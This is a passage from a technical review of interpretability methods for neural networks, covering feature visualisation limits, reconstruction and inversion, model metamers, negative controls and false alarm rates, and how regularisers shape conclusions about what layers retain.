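They say a viewer understands the unit if the viewer can use this information to predict the unit's response to a new input. Let $D$ be the viewer's rule for turning $V(f)$ into predictions. $D$ can be any rule, including the judgement of an expert with decades of experience.

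One simple rule is to predict the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum for every input, which is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$, there is another function $f'$ with the same extremes, $V(f') = V(f)$, for which

$$\max_x \left| f'(x) - D(V(f'))(x) \right| \ \ge\ \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

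For example, suppose the input is a single number from 0 to 1, and compare two units:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 0.1x + 9\max(0,\ x - 0.9)$$

The second unit's response rises slowly to 0.09 at $x = 0.9$ and then steeply to 1. Both units have their minimum response, 0, at $x = 0$ and their maximum, 1, at $x = 1$, so their visualisations are identical. At $x = 0.6$, the first gives 0.6 and the second gives 0.06. A viewer who has seen only the extremes must make the same prediction for both units at $x = 0.6$, and will be wrong by at least 0.27 for one of them. The viewer can't tell whether the response there is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The second unit is ordinary, since taking the larger of 0 and some value is one of the most common operations in neural networks.

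The proof uses a more extreme pair of functions. One stays at its minimum until halfway between $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$ and then rises to its maximum, while the other reaches its maximum by the halfway point and stays there. At the halfway point they differ by the whole range, so any prediction made for both is wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

Knowing more about the unit in advance could help, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the analysis for increasingly restricted kinds of function.

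| What the viewer knows about the function | Can the viewer predict $f(x)$, even roughly? | Can the viewer tell if $f(x)$ is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It consists of straight or flat pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
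| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that the viewer's predictions are not guaranteed to be right, although some may happen to be. Both units in the example are convex, never decrease and consist of straight pieces, so knowing any of these facts would not distinguish them. Knowing that the slope never exceeds 1 would distinguish them, because only the straight line can rise from 0 to 1 within that limit.

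The result for weighted sums is the most surprising, because these are about the simplest units a network could have. Take a recording of two samples, $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

$$u = 0.9a + 0.1(1-b), \qquad v = 0.1a + 0.9(1-b)$$

Both units respond most to (1, 0) and least to (0, 1). An expert would correctly describe the visualisation as a loud sample followed by silence, but couldn't tell from it that the first unit depends mostly on the loud sample and the second on the silence. The units differ on the recording (1, 1), where the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The picture of the cow in the field has the same limitation, because it shows everything that raises the response but not how much each part matters.

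Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser might help with weighted sums. If the search subtracts half the sum of the squared samples from the unit's output, the best input is (0.9, 0) for the first unit and (0.1, 0) for the second, so a viewer can tell the units apart. The theorem therefore fits pure maximisation better than it fits some of the methods people use.

### How often would a viewer be wrong?

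The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often visualisations mislead people. Every unit has a misleading counterpart with the same extremes, but training might rarely produce such counterparts. People can use visualisations to predict some responses better than chance, which is compatible with the theorem. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, and that viewers currently cannot tell which kind of unit they are looking at. They leave open how common misleading units are. I think this is the central practical question, because a method with no guarantee may still be useful if its error rate is low and known.

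They did test one prediction of the theory, that units which behave more linearly should be easier to interpret. For each of 84 units, they measured how sharply the search changed direction as it altered an image to activate the unit more strongly. Units whose searches turned less in the early steps were somewhat easier for people to interpret (the correlation between turning and interpretability was −0.36). A second measure of straightness, over the whole search, showed no relationship with interpretability, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

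Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while barely changing its ordinary behaviour, so they warn regulators and other outside auditors against relying on such visualisations.

### Why reconstructing a particular input is different

This theorem doesn't apply directly to feature inversion. It concerns a viewer who knows a unit's response at two extremes and wants to predict its other responses. Someone who inverts a representation usually starts with a narrower question about one input, such as whether a layer kept the colour of a particular apple. They can check the answer against the original photograph and repeat the test on thousands of other photographs.

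Inversion also has an advantage when routes through the network are compared. If each layer receives only the previous layer's output, a reconstruction that exactly matches the original's representation at layer 10 will also match it at every later layer, so only the layers before the tenth can respond differently. A visualisation of an output unit has no such match at any earlier layer. Real inversions match only approximately, as Neukirch and colleagues found with ConvNeXt.

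The bird call that Nussbaum recovered from the second layer of a network can be compared with an original recording. There is no original to compare with the noise produced by setting one species' output to 1, or with the EEG prototypes of Schirrmeister and Ball, even though their network is exactly invertible. Exact inversion shows which input the network maps to a chosen point, but not how the network responds to other inputs.

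However, having the original input doesn't rule out other inputs that produce the same output. Medical scanning and other imaging face the same problem. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (2026) notes that incomplete measurements can leave infinitely many solutions that fit them. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) formally describes how a reconstruction can be realistic and agree with the measurements but still contain false details.

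A better method can't always fix this, because two inputs can have the same representation. A method that gives one answer per representation must then give the same answer for both, and that answer must miss at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. For the layer that keeps only the sum of two samples, (3, 1) and (1, 3) are about 2.83 apart, so any reconstruction must be at least 1.41 from one of them. The proof about visualisations uses the same reasoning, with two functions in place of two inputs. In imaging, though, researchers can often bound the error. *Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) describes upper and lower bounds on the average and worst errors of the best possible reconstruction method.

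Repeated reconstructions can therefore support a general claim about what a layer retains, if the inspector can rule out that the reconstruction method added the detail. A visualisation only lets the inspector guess what a unit responds to. As the sceptics object, neither establishes what the network does with the information.

### Newer ways of making the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that future methods should either move well away from maximisation or make stronger assumptions about the network. They also recommend running their comparison of routes on any new method. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) did this for a method that starts from a real photograph and increases a unit's response, while penalising large departures from the photograph's own representation in a chosen layer. The altered photographs passed easily. On average, their activations were more similar to those of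 natural images in the class than the natural images' activations were to one another.

Some of this success follows from the design, since the starting image is natural and the penalty keeps the activations close to those of that image. Without the penalty, the images became more like ordinary feature visualisations. The pictures can still mislead. When the method altered a photograph of an iguana to increase the response for "school bus", it added features of a bus, although the network had not associated any part of the iguana with a bus. The paper therefore recommends using an attribution map to hide changes in parts of the photograph that did not matter to the unit.

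In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) address the problem in the middle layers more directly. They adjust an image until the spread of its activations in several layers resembles that of real reference photographs, rather than maximising a unit's response. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, assigned 99.9% of the resulting pictures to the intended class. It did so for only 21% of pictures from a standard maximisation method, which supports the sceptics' doubts about older visualisations. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognised 67% of the new pictures, compared with 69% of real photographs. People also found the new pictures easier to understand.

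The reference photographs may supply some of what viewers recognise. If every reference cow stands on grass, matching the activations will tend to add grass whether or not the unit uses it. Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem for units inside the network by giving more weight to activations that an attribution method scores as relevant to the unit, so the picture's reliability depends partly on that method. Their main text doesn't report the layer-by-layer comparison that Geirhos and colleagues recommend. A good score on that comparison would be weaker evidence here, because Görgün and colleagues directly optimise similarity in some of the layers compared.

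*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more basic reason for avoiding maximisation: the single best input can be very unusual. If a coin with a 60% chance of heads is tossed 100 times, the most probable sequence is all heads, but the tosses will almost always produce around 60. Similarly, an image that maximises a unit's response minus a regulariser's penalty may look nothing like the images that normally activate the unit.

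Zhou and colleagues instead draw samples from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of an image according to a diffusion model trained on natural images, $s(x)$ is the response under study, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour high responses. This avoids the exact situation in the theorem, because the samples also carry information about responses below the maximum. Take the two units from the earlier example, with every input from 0 to 1 equally common and $\beta = 5$. About 40% of samples for the straight line will be above 0.9, compared with 74% for the unit that rises steeply at the end. A viewer with many samples could tell them apart, but four would often be too few, and four is how many images Zhou and colleagues showed their raters for each feature. The raters found these sets clearer than those from two older methods. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge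 that the diffusion model may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it, and they advise always combining it with other evidence, such as real images that strongly activate the unit. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses it in roughly this way. It synthesises images for directions in a network's representation that are meant to correspond to concepts such as "boat" or "horse", compares them with real examples, and concludes only that they suggest "a degree of alignment". Real images would pass the comparison of routes automatically, but the theorem also applies to them, because the same five or ten images can activate two units most strongly even if the units respond differently to other images.

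To confirm a guess, researchers need new inputs on which it could fail. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at real images that strongly activated one unit of a classifier and found two descriptions that fitted them, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". They then generated new images from each description and measured how reliably the unit responded. The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coats, so they rejected the first description. Generated images seem reasonable for this purpose, at least for output units. *CoSy* (2024) compared generated and real images of 50 classes and found that the output units of several classifiers responded to both in much the same way.

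Even the coat description could misidentify the feature the unit responds to. A generator prompted for a curly, dense coat will probably produce a picture of a dog, and the unit may respond to some other feature of the dog. Testing this would require pictures of straight-haired dogs and of curly-haired things that aren't dogs.

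## The case for inspection with controls

Pictures of straight-haired dogs would show how often the unit responds when its supposed feature is missing. Researchers can test an inspector in a similar way. They make reconstructions in cases where they know the information is absent, show them to the inspector, and count how often the inspector still reports seeing it. This test is a *negative control*, and the proportion of these reconstructions that lead to a mistaken report is the *false alarm rate*.

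A third position on inspection treats an expert's reading of a reconstruction as a diagnostic test, whose value depends on its error rates. A doctor interpreting a blood test needs to know how often it comes back positive in people with the disease and in people without it. Depending on its error rates, the same reading of a reconstruction could be strong evidence or almost worthless, and nobody can tell which from the reconstruction alone.

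### What a convincing reconstruction is worth

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, make this argument for science in general. They study how to reconstruct what people see from their brain activity, a field in which *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) had found realistic images that generalised poorly. Let $T$ mean that what the expert sees in a reconstruction really came from the representation, and let $C$ mean that the expert finds it convincing. The strength of the evidence is then the likelihood ratio

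$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \text{not } T)}$$

The numerator is the hit rate and the denominator is the false alarm rate. By Bayes's theorem, a convincing result multiplies the odds that $T$ is true by $\Lambda$.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the false alarm rate matters. Suppose a radiologist reports a fracture in 90% of reconstructions when the layer has kept it, and in 60% when the layer has lost it. The ratio of these rates is 1.5, so even odds become 3 to 2, or a 60% chance that the layer kept the fracture. If the radiologist still reports 90% of the kept fractures but the false alarm rate is only 5%, the ratio is 18 and even odds rise to about 95%. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the chance was only 10% beforehand, a ratio of 18 raises it to 67%.

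Researchers often report the hit rate but not the false alarm rate, as Rathjens and colleagues did when they counted the missed objects that faded from a detector's reconstructions. Nussbaum measured neither rate for the recovered bird call, though the false alarm rate should be low for a method with no knowledge of birdsong.

The false alarm rate can also depend on the input. The layer that outputs only the sum of two samples discards their order, but its generative decoder still returns (3, 1) three times out of four and (1, 3) otherwise. If an inspector takes a match with the original as a sign that the layer kept the order, the false alarm rate is therefore 75% when the original is (3, 1) and 25% when it is (1, 3). If a layer that keeps the order always produces a match, the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate is 1.3 for the common input and 4 for the rare one. For the same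 reason, the blue apple that Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered from AlexNet is better evidence that the network kept colour than a red apple would have been.

### Why a better-looking picture is not better evidence

Information about the original reaches the expert through a chain of steps. The network turns the original into a representation, the decoder turns the representation into a reconstruction, and the expert turns the reconstruction into a verdict. If each step works only from the one before, a theorem called the data-processing inequality applies:

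$$I(X; \text{representation}) \ge I(X; \text{reconstruction}) \ge I(X; \text{verdict})$$

Here $X is some property of the original, such as the colour of the apple, and $I$ measures how much we can learn about one thing from another. Each step can lose information about $X$ but cannot add any. Kamitani and Shirakawa sum this up as "polishing cannot add evidence". Sharpening a reconstruction, raising its resolution or having another AI model grade its appearance all come after the representation, so none of them can reveal anything about the apple that isn't in the representation.

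A better decoder can still help by losing less of the information in the representation, as Dosovitskiy and Brox's did with colour. But a reconstruction can also look more accurate because of information that didn't come from the representation, for example if the decoder was trained on the test picture, or if someone compares several reconstructions with the original and keeps the closest.

Kamitani and Shirakawa think convincing outputs impress people because people misjudge how unlikely a lucky match is. A viewer imagines all the pictures that could have appeared, but a generator reaches only a small part of that range. In their running example, the viewer imagines a million possible outputs, while the generator produces a convincing one by luck 1 time in 50. With a hit rate of 90%, the viewer feels that the evidence has a ratio of 900,000, but the true ratio is 45. They call the gap *phantom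 evidence* and define it as

$$\Delta = \log \frac{N}{k_{\text{eff}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of outputs the viewer imagines and $k_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number the generator can reach, here 50. Higher resolution increases $N$, because there are more possible arrangements of pixels, but it does nothing for $k_{\text{eff}}$. The picture becomes more impressive and the evidence stays the same.

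The ratio also depends on the judge's task. Kamitani and Shirakawa suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, which gives realism a ratio of only 1.06. If the judge instead has to pick the true original out of 100 candidates, genuine reconstructions might succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, which gives a ratio of 90 for the same pictures. The wrong candidates have to be similar to the right one, because even a poor reconstruction of a blackbird recording would be easy to match to its source if the other 99 recordings were of traffic.

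### The best of five

A generative decoder gives a different picture each time it runs, so it is easy to run it several times and show the best result. If each attempt has a probability $\gamma$ of looking convincing, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $m$ attempts does is

$$1 - (1 - \gamma)^m$$

Suppose one attempt convinces the expert 90% of the time when the information is present and 30% of the time when it is absent, a ratio of 3. For the best of five attempts, these figures rise to almost 100% and 83%, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Starting from even odds, a convincing picture then raises the probability that the information is present to only 55%, compared with 75% for a single attempt. A low false alarm rate helps only partly. A rate of 5% for one attempt rises to 23% for the best of five, and the ratio falls from 18 to 4.4.

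Showing many good reconstructions helps less than their number suggests. Results from the same decoder tend to share its errors, and in a simple model with a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair, $n$ results are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a gallery of 100 reconstructions is worth about nine, and no gallery, however large, is worth more than ten.

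### Controls for a network

Kamitani and Shirakawa want a negative control to match the real case in everything that could make the result convincing, except the information itself. The simplest such control for a reconstruction is to shuffle the activations between inputs. For example, the decoder receives the activations recorded for one bird, and an expert compares the resulting sound with a recording of another bird. The false alarm rate is how often the expert says of such mismatched pairs that the reconstruction preserved the call.

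The right swap depends on the question. Replacing a robin's activations with a wren's tests whether information about the species survived. To test whether the details of one robin's song survived, researchers need to replace its activations with another robin's, because a decoder that received only the word "robin" could generate a plausible song and pass the species test.

Scrambling the numbers within one representation would be a poor control. The decoder would probably produce rubbish that any expert would reject, so the false alarm rate would look reassuringly low. *PhysSAE* (2026), which examines networks trained to solve physics equations, reports a similar problem. Shuffling a quantity across the points of a grid destroys its smoothness, so every smooth quantity easily beat this control. A result can also beat one control but do poorly against another. In *What Would Falsify It?*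 (2026), an intervention on a language model had a larger effect than a random control, but a control built from shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect.

An expert can test whether training is responsible for what they see by also inspecting reconstructions from an untrained network with the same layers but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison for interpretability generally. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead salmon. The paper lists many methods that have likewise produced plausible explanations of randomised networks.

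Untrained networks retain much of their input. He, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation*, found that a decoder reconstructed images better from an untrained network than from a trained one. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) reported the same result for images reconstructed by searching from noise. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of each layer's own input a decoder could recover from its output. Averaged over the layers, recovery was lower with trained weights than with random ones in 10 of 13 models, though most differences were small. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that training discards information that is irrelevant to classification and makes the rest harder to decode.

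An untrained network is the wrong control for some claims. Suppose an expert hears a bird call in a reconstruction from an untrained network. The expert may be right that the layer retained the call, in which case this is not a false alarm. But the result is strong evidence against a claim that a trained network learned to preserve calls, because the untrained network preserved them too.

Experts should also judge without knowing which reconstructions are controls. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology and found that effects were about 27% larger when the researchers were not blind to the treatment, though the paired experiments may have differed in other ways. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* found no overall difference between blinded and unblinded experiments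 in 7,140 comparisons. It did find a small difference where researchers had scored an animal's behaviour, but not where they had measured the volume of damaged brain tissue. Judging whether a noisy sound contains a robin is more like scoring behaviour than measuring tissue.

Statisticians have a format for blind judging, called a lineup. Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) used it in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* for plots of the errors a statistical model leaves unexplained. They hid the real plot among 19 plots simulated from a model with no flaws, and asked people who had not seen the real one to pick the most different plot. If the real plot is no different from the rest, a person has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. Researchers could adapt this to birdsong by playing an expert one original recording and 20 reconstructions, 19 of them from other recordings, and asking which reconstruction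 matches the original.

The reconstructions should also be an unselected sample. Researchers can choose the inputs at random from recordings the decoder did not train on, fix the number of runs and the criteria for judging in advance, and show the expert every result. If they select, the controls must go through the same selection. In the best-of-five example, a control with only one attempt would give a false alarm rate of 30%, but the true rate for the whole procedure is 83%.

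The rate can also be higher than expected, so it is worth measuring even when the answer seems obvious. Spiridonov and colleagues trained some decoders on mismatched pairs of inputs and outputs, which should have left nothing to recover. The largest of these decoders still averaged 0.12 on new data, on a scale where 1 is perfect recovery.

### Discounting the decoder's own losses

A missing detail is also ambiguous, because either the network or the decoder may have lost it. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, designed a method called ClaDec to distinguish these causes. They freeze a trained image classifier and train a decoder to reconstruct pictures from one of its layers. They then use the same architecture for an ordinary autoencoder, a network trained only to compress and restore pictures. The inspector sees the original and both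 reconstructions side by side. Schneider and Vlachos attribute a missing detail to the classifier only if the autoencoder preserves it.

They tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. When they reconstructed handbags from the classifier's last layer, the detailed texture was missing. The autoencoder's version lacked it too, so its absence was not evidence about the classifier. Only the autoencoder's version kept the handbags' shades of grey, so they concluded that the classifier does not use precise shades to recognise these objects.

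To check that the reconstructions reflected the classifier, Schneider and Vlachos trained new classifiers on the two sets of pictures. The reconstructions from the classifier's layers were always further from the originals, but they were better training material:

| Layer, counted from the end | Reconstruction error: classifier | Reconstruction error: autoencoder | New classifier's accuracy: classifier's pictures | New classifier's accuracy: autoencoder's pictures |
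|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 28.6 | 8.5 | 89.0% | 83.0% |
| Third from last | 4.6 | 3.6 | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| Fifth from last | 1.9 | 1.9 | 87.8% | 87.5% |

The classifier's reconstructions contain less of the picture but more of the information needed for the task, as one would hope if they reflect the classifier. The large difference at the last layer is less impressive than it looks, because that layer holds one score for each category, and a decoder could do well by drawing a typical handbag whenever the handbag score was highest.

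The result also depends on the network and the data. Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, repeated the test with larger networks and with CIFAR-100, a harder collection of colour photographs in 100 categories. The classifier's reconstructions still did better than the autoencoder's at most layers, but on CIFAR-100 they did worse at the last layer. With one network, new classifiers reached 39% accuracy on the classifier's reconstructions from that layer and 51% on the autoencoder's.

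A high score on this test does not mean that a person could learn anything from the pictures. In a variant of the method, Schneider and Vlachos trained the decoder only to produce images that the original classifier would label correctly. People could not recognise the images, but a new classifier trained on them reached 90%, compared with 88% for ordinary reconstructions from the same layer.

ClaDec improves on showing the classifier's reconstruction alone. Dosovitskiy and Brox made a similar comparison in 2015 and took the gap between the autoencoder's and the classifier's reconstructions as an estimate of how much information AlexNet had lost because its training did not reward reconstruction. But the gap may also include information that the classifier kept in a form that is hard to decode. The autoencoder's encoder and decoder train together, so the encoder learns to store information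 in a form the decoder can use, while the frozen classifier makes no such adjustment.

The autoencoder is also the wrong control for detail that a decoder invents, because it receives the original picture and so shows what the decoder can do when the information is available. Suppose a representation contains no colour, but the decoder has learned that skies are blue. The decoder will paint the sky blue and the autoencoder will correctly do the same, so comparing their pictures will not show that the decoder invented the colour. To find out how often this happens, an inspector needs a case where the colour is known to be absent from the representation. Schneider and Vlachos's study with 59 members of the public had no such condition and left out the autoencoder's pictures, so it cannot provide a false alarm rate.

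### Limits and costs

Kamitani and Shirakawa concentrate on the false alarm rate because they assume that genuine results nearly always look convincing. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails, especially when the test is hard. Suppose a stricter test lowers the false alarm rate from 30% to 15% but also lowers the hit rate from 90% to 30%. The ratio of hit rate to false alarm rate falls from 3 to 2, so the stricter test is worse. They therefore recommend the test with the highest ratio, even if another has a lower false alarm rate.

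They also concede that a clean control is sometimes impossible to build. If the information affects everything the expert sees, researchers can't remove it without changing the picture in other ways. Removing the shape of a lesion from a representation would probably also alter the lesion's border, texture and shading. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest using several imperfect controls and checking whether they agree. Counting attempts is also difficult, because there is no unique list of the analyses a researcher might have tried. They ask for a record of the analyses the researchers actually ran.

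An error rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. A rate measured with robins and wrens is a poor guide to the rate for two species of warbler that even experts confuse, and a new decoder could change the rate completely. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore ask researchers to report which kind of absence they tested and on what data. Anyone who later relies on the rate has to judge whether their own case is similar enough.

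Open-ended inspection is harder to test. The panel that noticed eyeliner in Lang and colleagues' images was not answering a prepared question, so no one could have chosen in advance which information to remove. Researchers could still run the whole procedure on a network with random weights, or on image changes that don't affect the classifier, and count how many findings the experts report. This check would have been especially useful here because the panel could explain effects in either direction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations, and Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that a result with a ratio near 1 can be a useful source of hypotheses. Schirrmeister and Ball's finding about slow EEG activity began as this kind of exploration, without such a control.

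The most practical objection is that controls take a lot of expert time. An expert would have to judge 59 control reconstructions without a single false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the false-alarm rate is below 5%. Measuring the hit rate takes more judgements, and all of this work covers only one question about one layer. Lineups can also need many people. In *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 people picked out the real plot, when guessing would have produced three or four. A result at least that strong had a 1.7% probability of occurring by chance. The participants came from an online marketplace, where 73 radiologists would be much harder to find.

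Automated methods avoid most of this work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 randomised versions of a network are enough for a test at the usual 5% level, and that some kinds take almost no computation to produce. A human inspector would have to look at all of them. Li and colleagues accept that nobody should use a lineup where an adequate conventional test exists, because a lineup takes more labour. But a conventional test can detect only one kind of fault, which someone has to specify, while a person looking at a lineup may notice any of several kinds. Researchers could therefore let experts explore without controls, and use controls only for the few findings that someone intends to act on.

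## Does the reconstruction show the model or the method that made it?

A high false alarm rate shows that a procedure misleads inspectors, but not where the misleading detail comes from. To find out, researchers can keep the network fixed and change the reconstruction method. If a layer's response to a photograph of a dog yields a dog with one method and static with another, the method must account for some of what the inspector sees. Researchers can also keep the method and remove the information it is supposed to use. Most comparisons of methods involve image classifiers. The clearest experiments that remove information come from studies that use brain scans to reconstruct what people see.

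### Metamers that people cannot recognise

Without a regulariser, Mahendran and Vedaldi's search produces a metamer of the original, which is a different input with the same representation at the chosen layer. In studies from 2019 and 2023, Feather and colleagues tested whether people could recognise such inputs.

In their later study, whose design Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Feather and colleagues made metamers of photographs from successive layers of more than a dozen image networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. They asked people to sort each metamer into one of 16 categories. People could still interpret some of the metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers resembled noise, and accuracy fell close to the chance level of about 6%. The same thing happened with two networks that recognise spoken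 words, where listeners had 793 words to choose from.

Feather and colleagues also tried several changes to the networks' training. Adversarial training, in which a network also learns from images altered slightly to fool it, helped most. It made metamers easier to recognise but didn't close the gap between networks and people.

The deep layers may still have retained information about the objects in the photographs, as the layer that outputs the sum of two samples illustrates. Suppose that in every real recording the first sample is three times the second, as in (3, 1) or (6, 2). The sum then identifies each real recording exactly, since a sum of 4 can only come from (3, 1). A search from noise at (0, 1) still ends at (1.5, 2.5), which resembles no real recording. This metamer correctly shows that the layer would also output 4 for an input that never occurs, but not that the layer confuses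 any two real recordings.

There is plenty of room for such inputs. Xu and colleagues, whose own work concerns networks that process graphs, give the number of independent directions in which a small change to an input leaves the representation unchanged:

$$\dim = d - r$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the input, and $r$ is the number of independent directions in which a small change affects the representation. For the two-sample layer, $d - r = 2 - 1 = 1$. AlexNet takes in 154,587 values and outputs 1,000, so $r$ is at most 1,000 and there are at least 153,587 independent directions in which a small change does not affect its output. When a search starts from noise, matching the output does not require removing the noise in any of these directions.

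How much an unrecognisable metamer matters depends on the inputs the network will receive. Someone worried about tampering should care that a network responds to static as it does to a picture of a dog. A radiologist who wants to know what information a network retains from ordinary X-rays should care more about whether it can distinguish one X-ray from another, and such a metamer is little evidence of that.

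### Matching several networks at once

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, obtained much more recognisable metamers from late layers by matching several networks together. Their search adjusts the image to match one network for ten steps, then the next, and rotates through the set for 40,000 steps. One set contained four convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50. The researchers expected an image that matched all four to keep what the task requires and lose the peculiarities of each network.

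They measured recognisability with about 25 other classifiers, not with people. On average, these classifiers recognised 48% of metamers from early layers, 55% from middle layers and 42% from late ones. In most of the researchers' previous experiments, the rate for late layers had been below 20%. Feather and colleagues had found that recognition by other networks strongly predicts recognition by people, which gives some reason to expect that people would also do better with these images. However, sets of standard transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, gave poor metamers at late layers, and adversarially trained ones gave natural-looking images that other classifiers often failed to recognise.

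Metamers that match several networks at once are less useful for auditing a single network than they look. Suppose network A outputs the sum of two samples and network B outputs the first minus the second. For the recording (3, 1), A gives 4 and B gives 2, and the only input that matches both is (3, 1). The reconstruction is perfect, although neither network kept the recording. An inspector who thought it showed A's representation would wrongly report that A had preserved the order of the samples. In effect, B has acted as a regulariser for A. Matching several networks helps to show what they have in common, but it removes the peculiarities of each network, which an auditor is often looking for.

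### One network, three regularisers

Nanda and colleagues tested how much the regulariser affects the verdict. For each network, they reconstructed 100 randomly chosen images from the layer just before the output, using three versions of the search. The first had no regulariser. The second favoured natural-looking images by penalising fine detail and abrupt changes. The third favoured images that looked as different as possible from the original while still matching its representation.

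They scored each reconstruction by whether it looked more like the original or more like the noise from which the search had started. If $x_r$ is the reconstruction, $x_t$ the original, $x_0$ the starting noise and $d$ the perceived difference between two images, a network's alignment with human perception is the proportion of reconstructions for which

$$d(x_r, x_t) < d(x_r, x_0)$$

The values of $d$ come from LPIPS, an automated stand-in for human judges that uses the early layers of an image network, adjusted to agree with people's judgements of similarity. The table shows results for five networks, some trained on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories) and the others on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories).

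| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Alignment: no regulariser | Alignment: natural-looking images favoured | Alignment: dissimilar images favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet50, standard training | 76.1% | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| ImageNet ResNet50, adversarial training | 62.8% | 51.0% | 45.8% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, standard training | 94.9% | 0% | 21.1% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, adversarial training | 80.8% | 63.3% | 79.0% | 0.3% |
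| CIFAR-10 VGG16, adversarial training | 79.8% | 0.3% | 41.4% | 1.0% |

Whether the adversarially trained ResNet18 appeared to closely match human perception depended entirely on the regulariser. Nanda and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Feather and colleagues used no regulariser and found little in common between late layers and human perception, while researchers who favoured natural-looking images reached more optimistic conclusions.

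The regulariser also changes comparisons between networks. Without one, the adversarially trained VGG16 seems no better than a network with standard training, and far worse than the adversarially trained ResNet18. With the regulariser that favours natural-looking images, the VGG16 scores about half as high as the ResNet18 and twice as high as the network with standard training.

The standard ResNet50 scored 0% without a regulariser, yet it classifies 76% of photographs correctly using the same layer. The layer must therefore distinguish many kinds of photograph, even though the images this search produced looked more like noise.

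Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks without a regulariser, because they think one that favours natural-looking images overstates alignment. This seems sensible for that purpose, but a search without a regulariser leaves the starting noise in place wherever the layer doesn't respond to it, which tends to make the reconstruction look worse than the information would allow. The researchers also found that searches using the regulariser for natural-looking images could not reconstruct originals that were themselves noise. If an expert needs to judge fine texture in a scan or hiss in a recording, a regulariser that suppresses these details can make the network appear to have lost them.

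### How well the stand-in matched people

The numbers in the table are less certain than they look. Nanda and colleagues averaged four versions of LPIPS, and the 16% for the standard ResNet50 has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points across them. One version must therefore have favoured the original for about half of the reconstructions or more, while the others did so for very few. The 0.3% for the adversarially trained ResNet18 is also uncertain because the search used the same kind of measure to push the image away from the original, so people might have seen more resemblance than the score indicates.

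The researchers also ran surveys on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but only with reconstructions made without a regulariser. Three workers judged each set of 100 images. Given the same choice between the original and the starting noise, the workers matched 99.5% of reconstructions from the adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet50 to the original, while LPIPS matched 53.6%. For the standard ResNet50, workers matched 5.3% and LPIPS matched 0.4%.

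In another survey, workers matched each reconstruction to one of three originals, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. They were right 38% of the time for the standard ResNet50 and 99.5% of the time for the adversarially trained one. When the three originals were similar, accuracy for the adversarially trained model fell only to 97%. People can therefore see the difference between the two kinds of training, and it is larger than LPIPS suggested.

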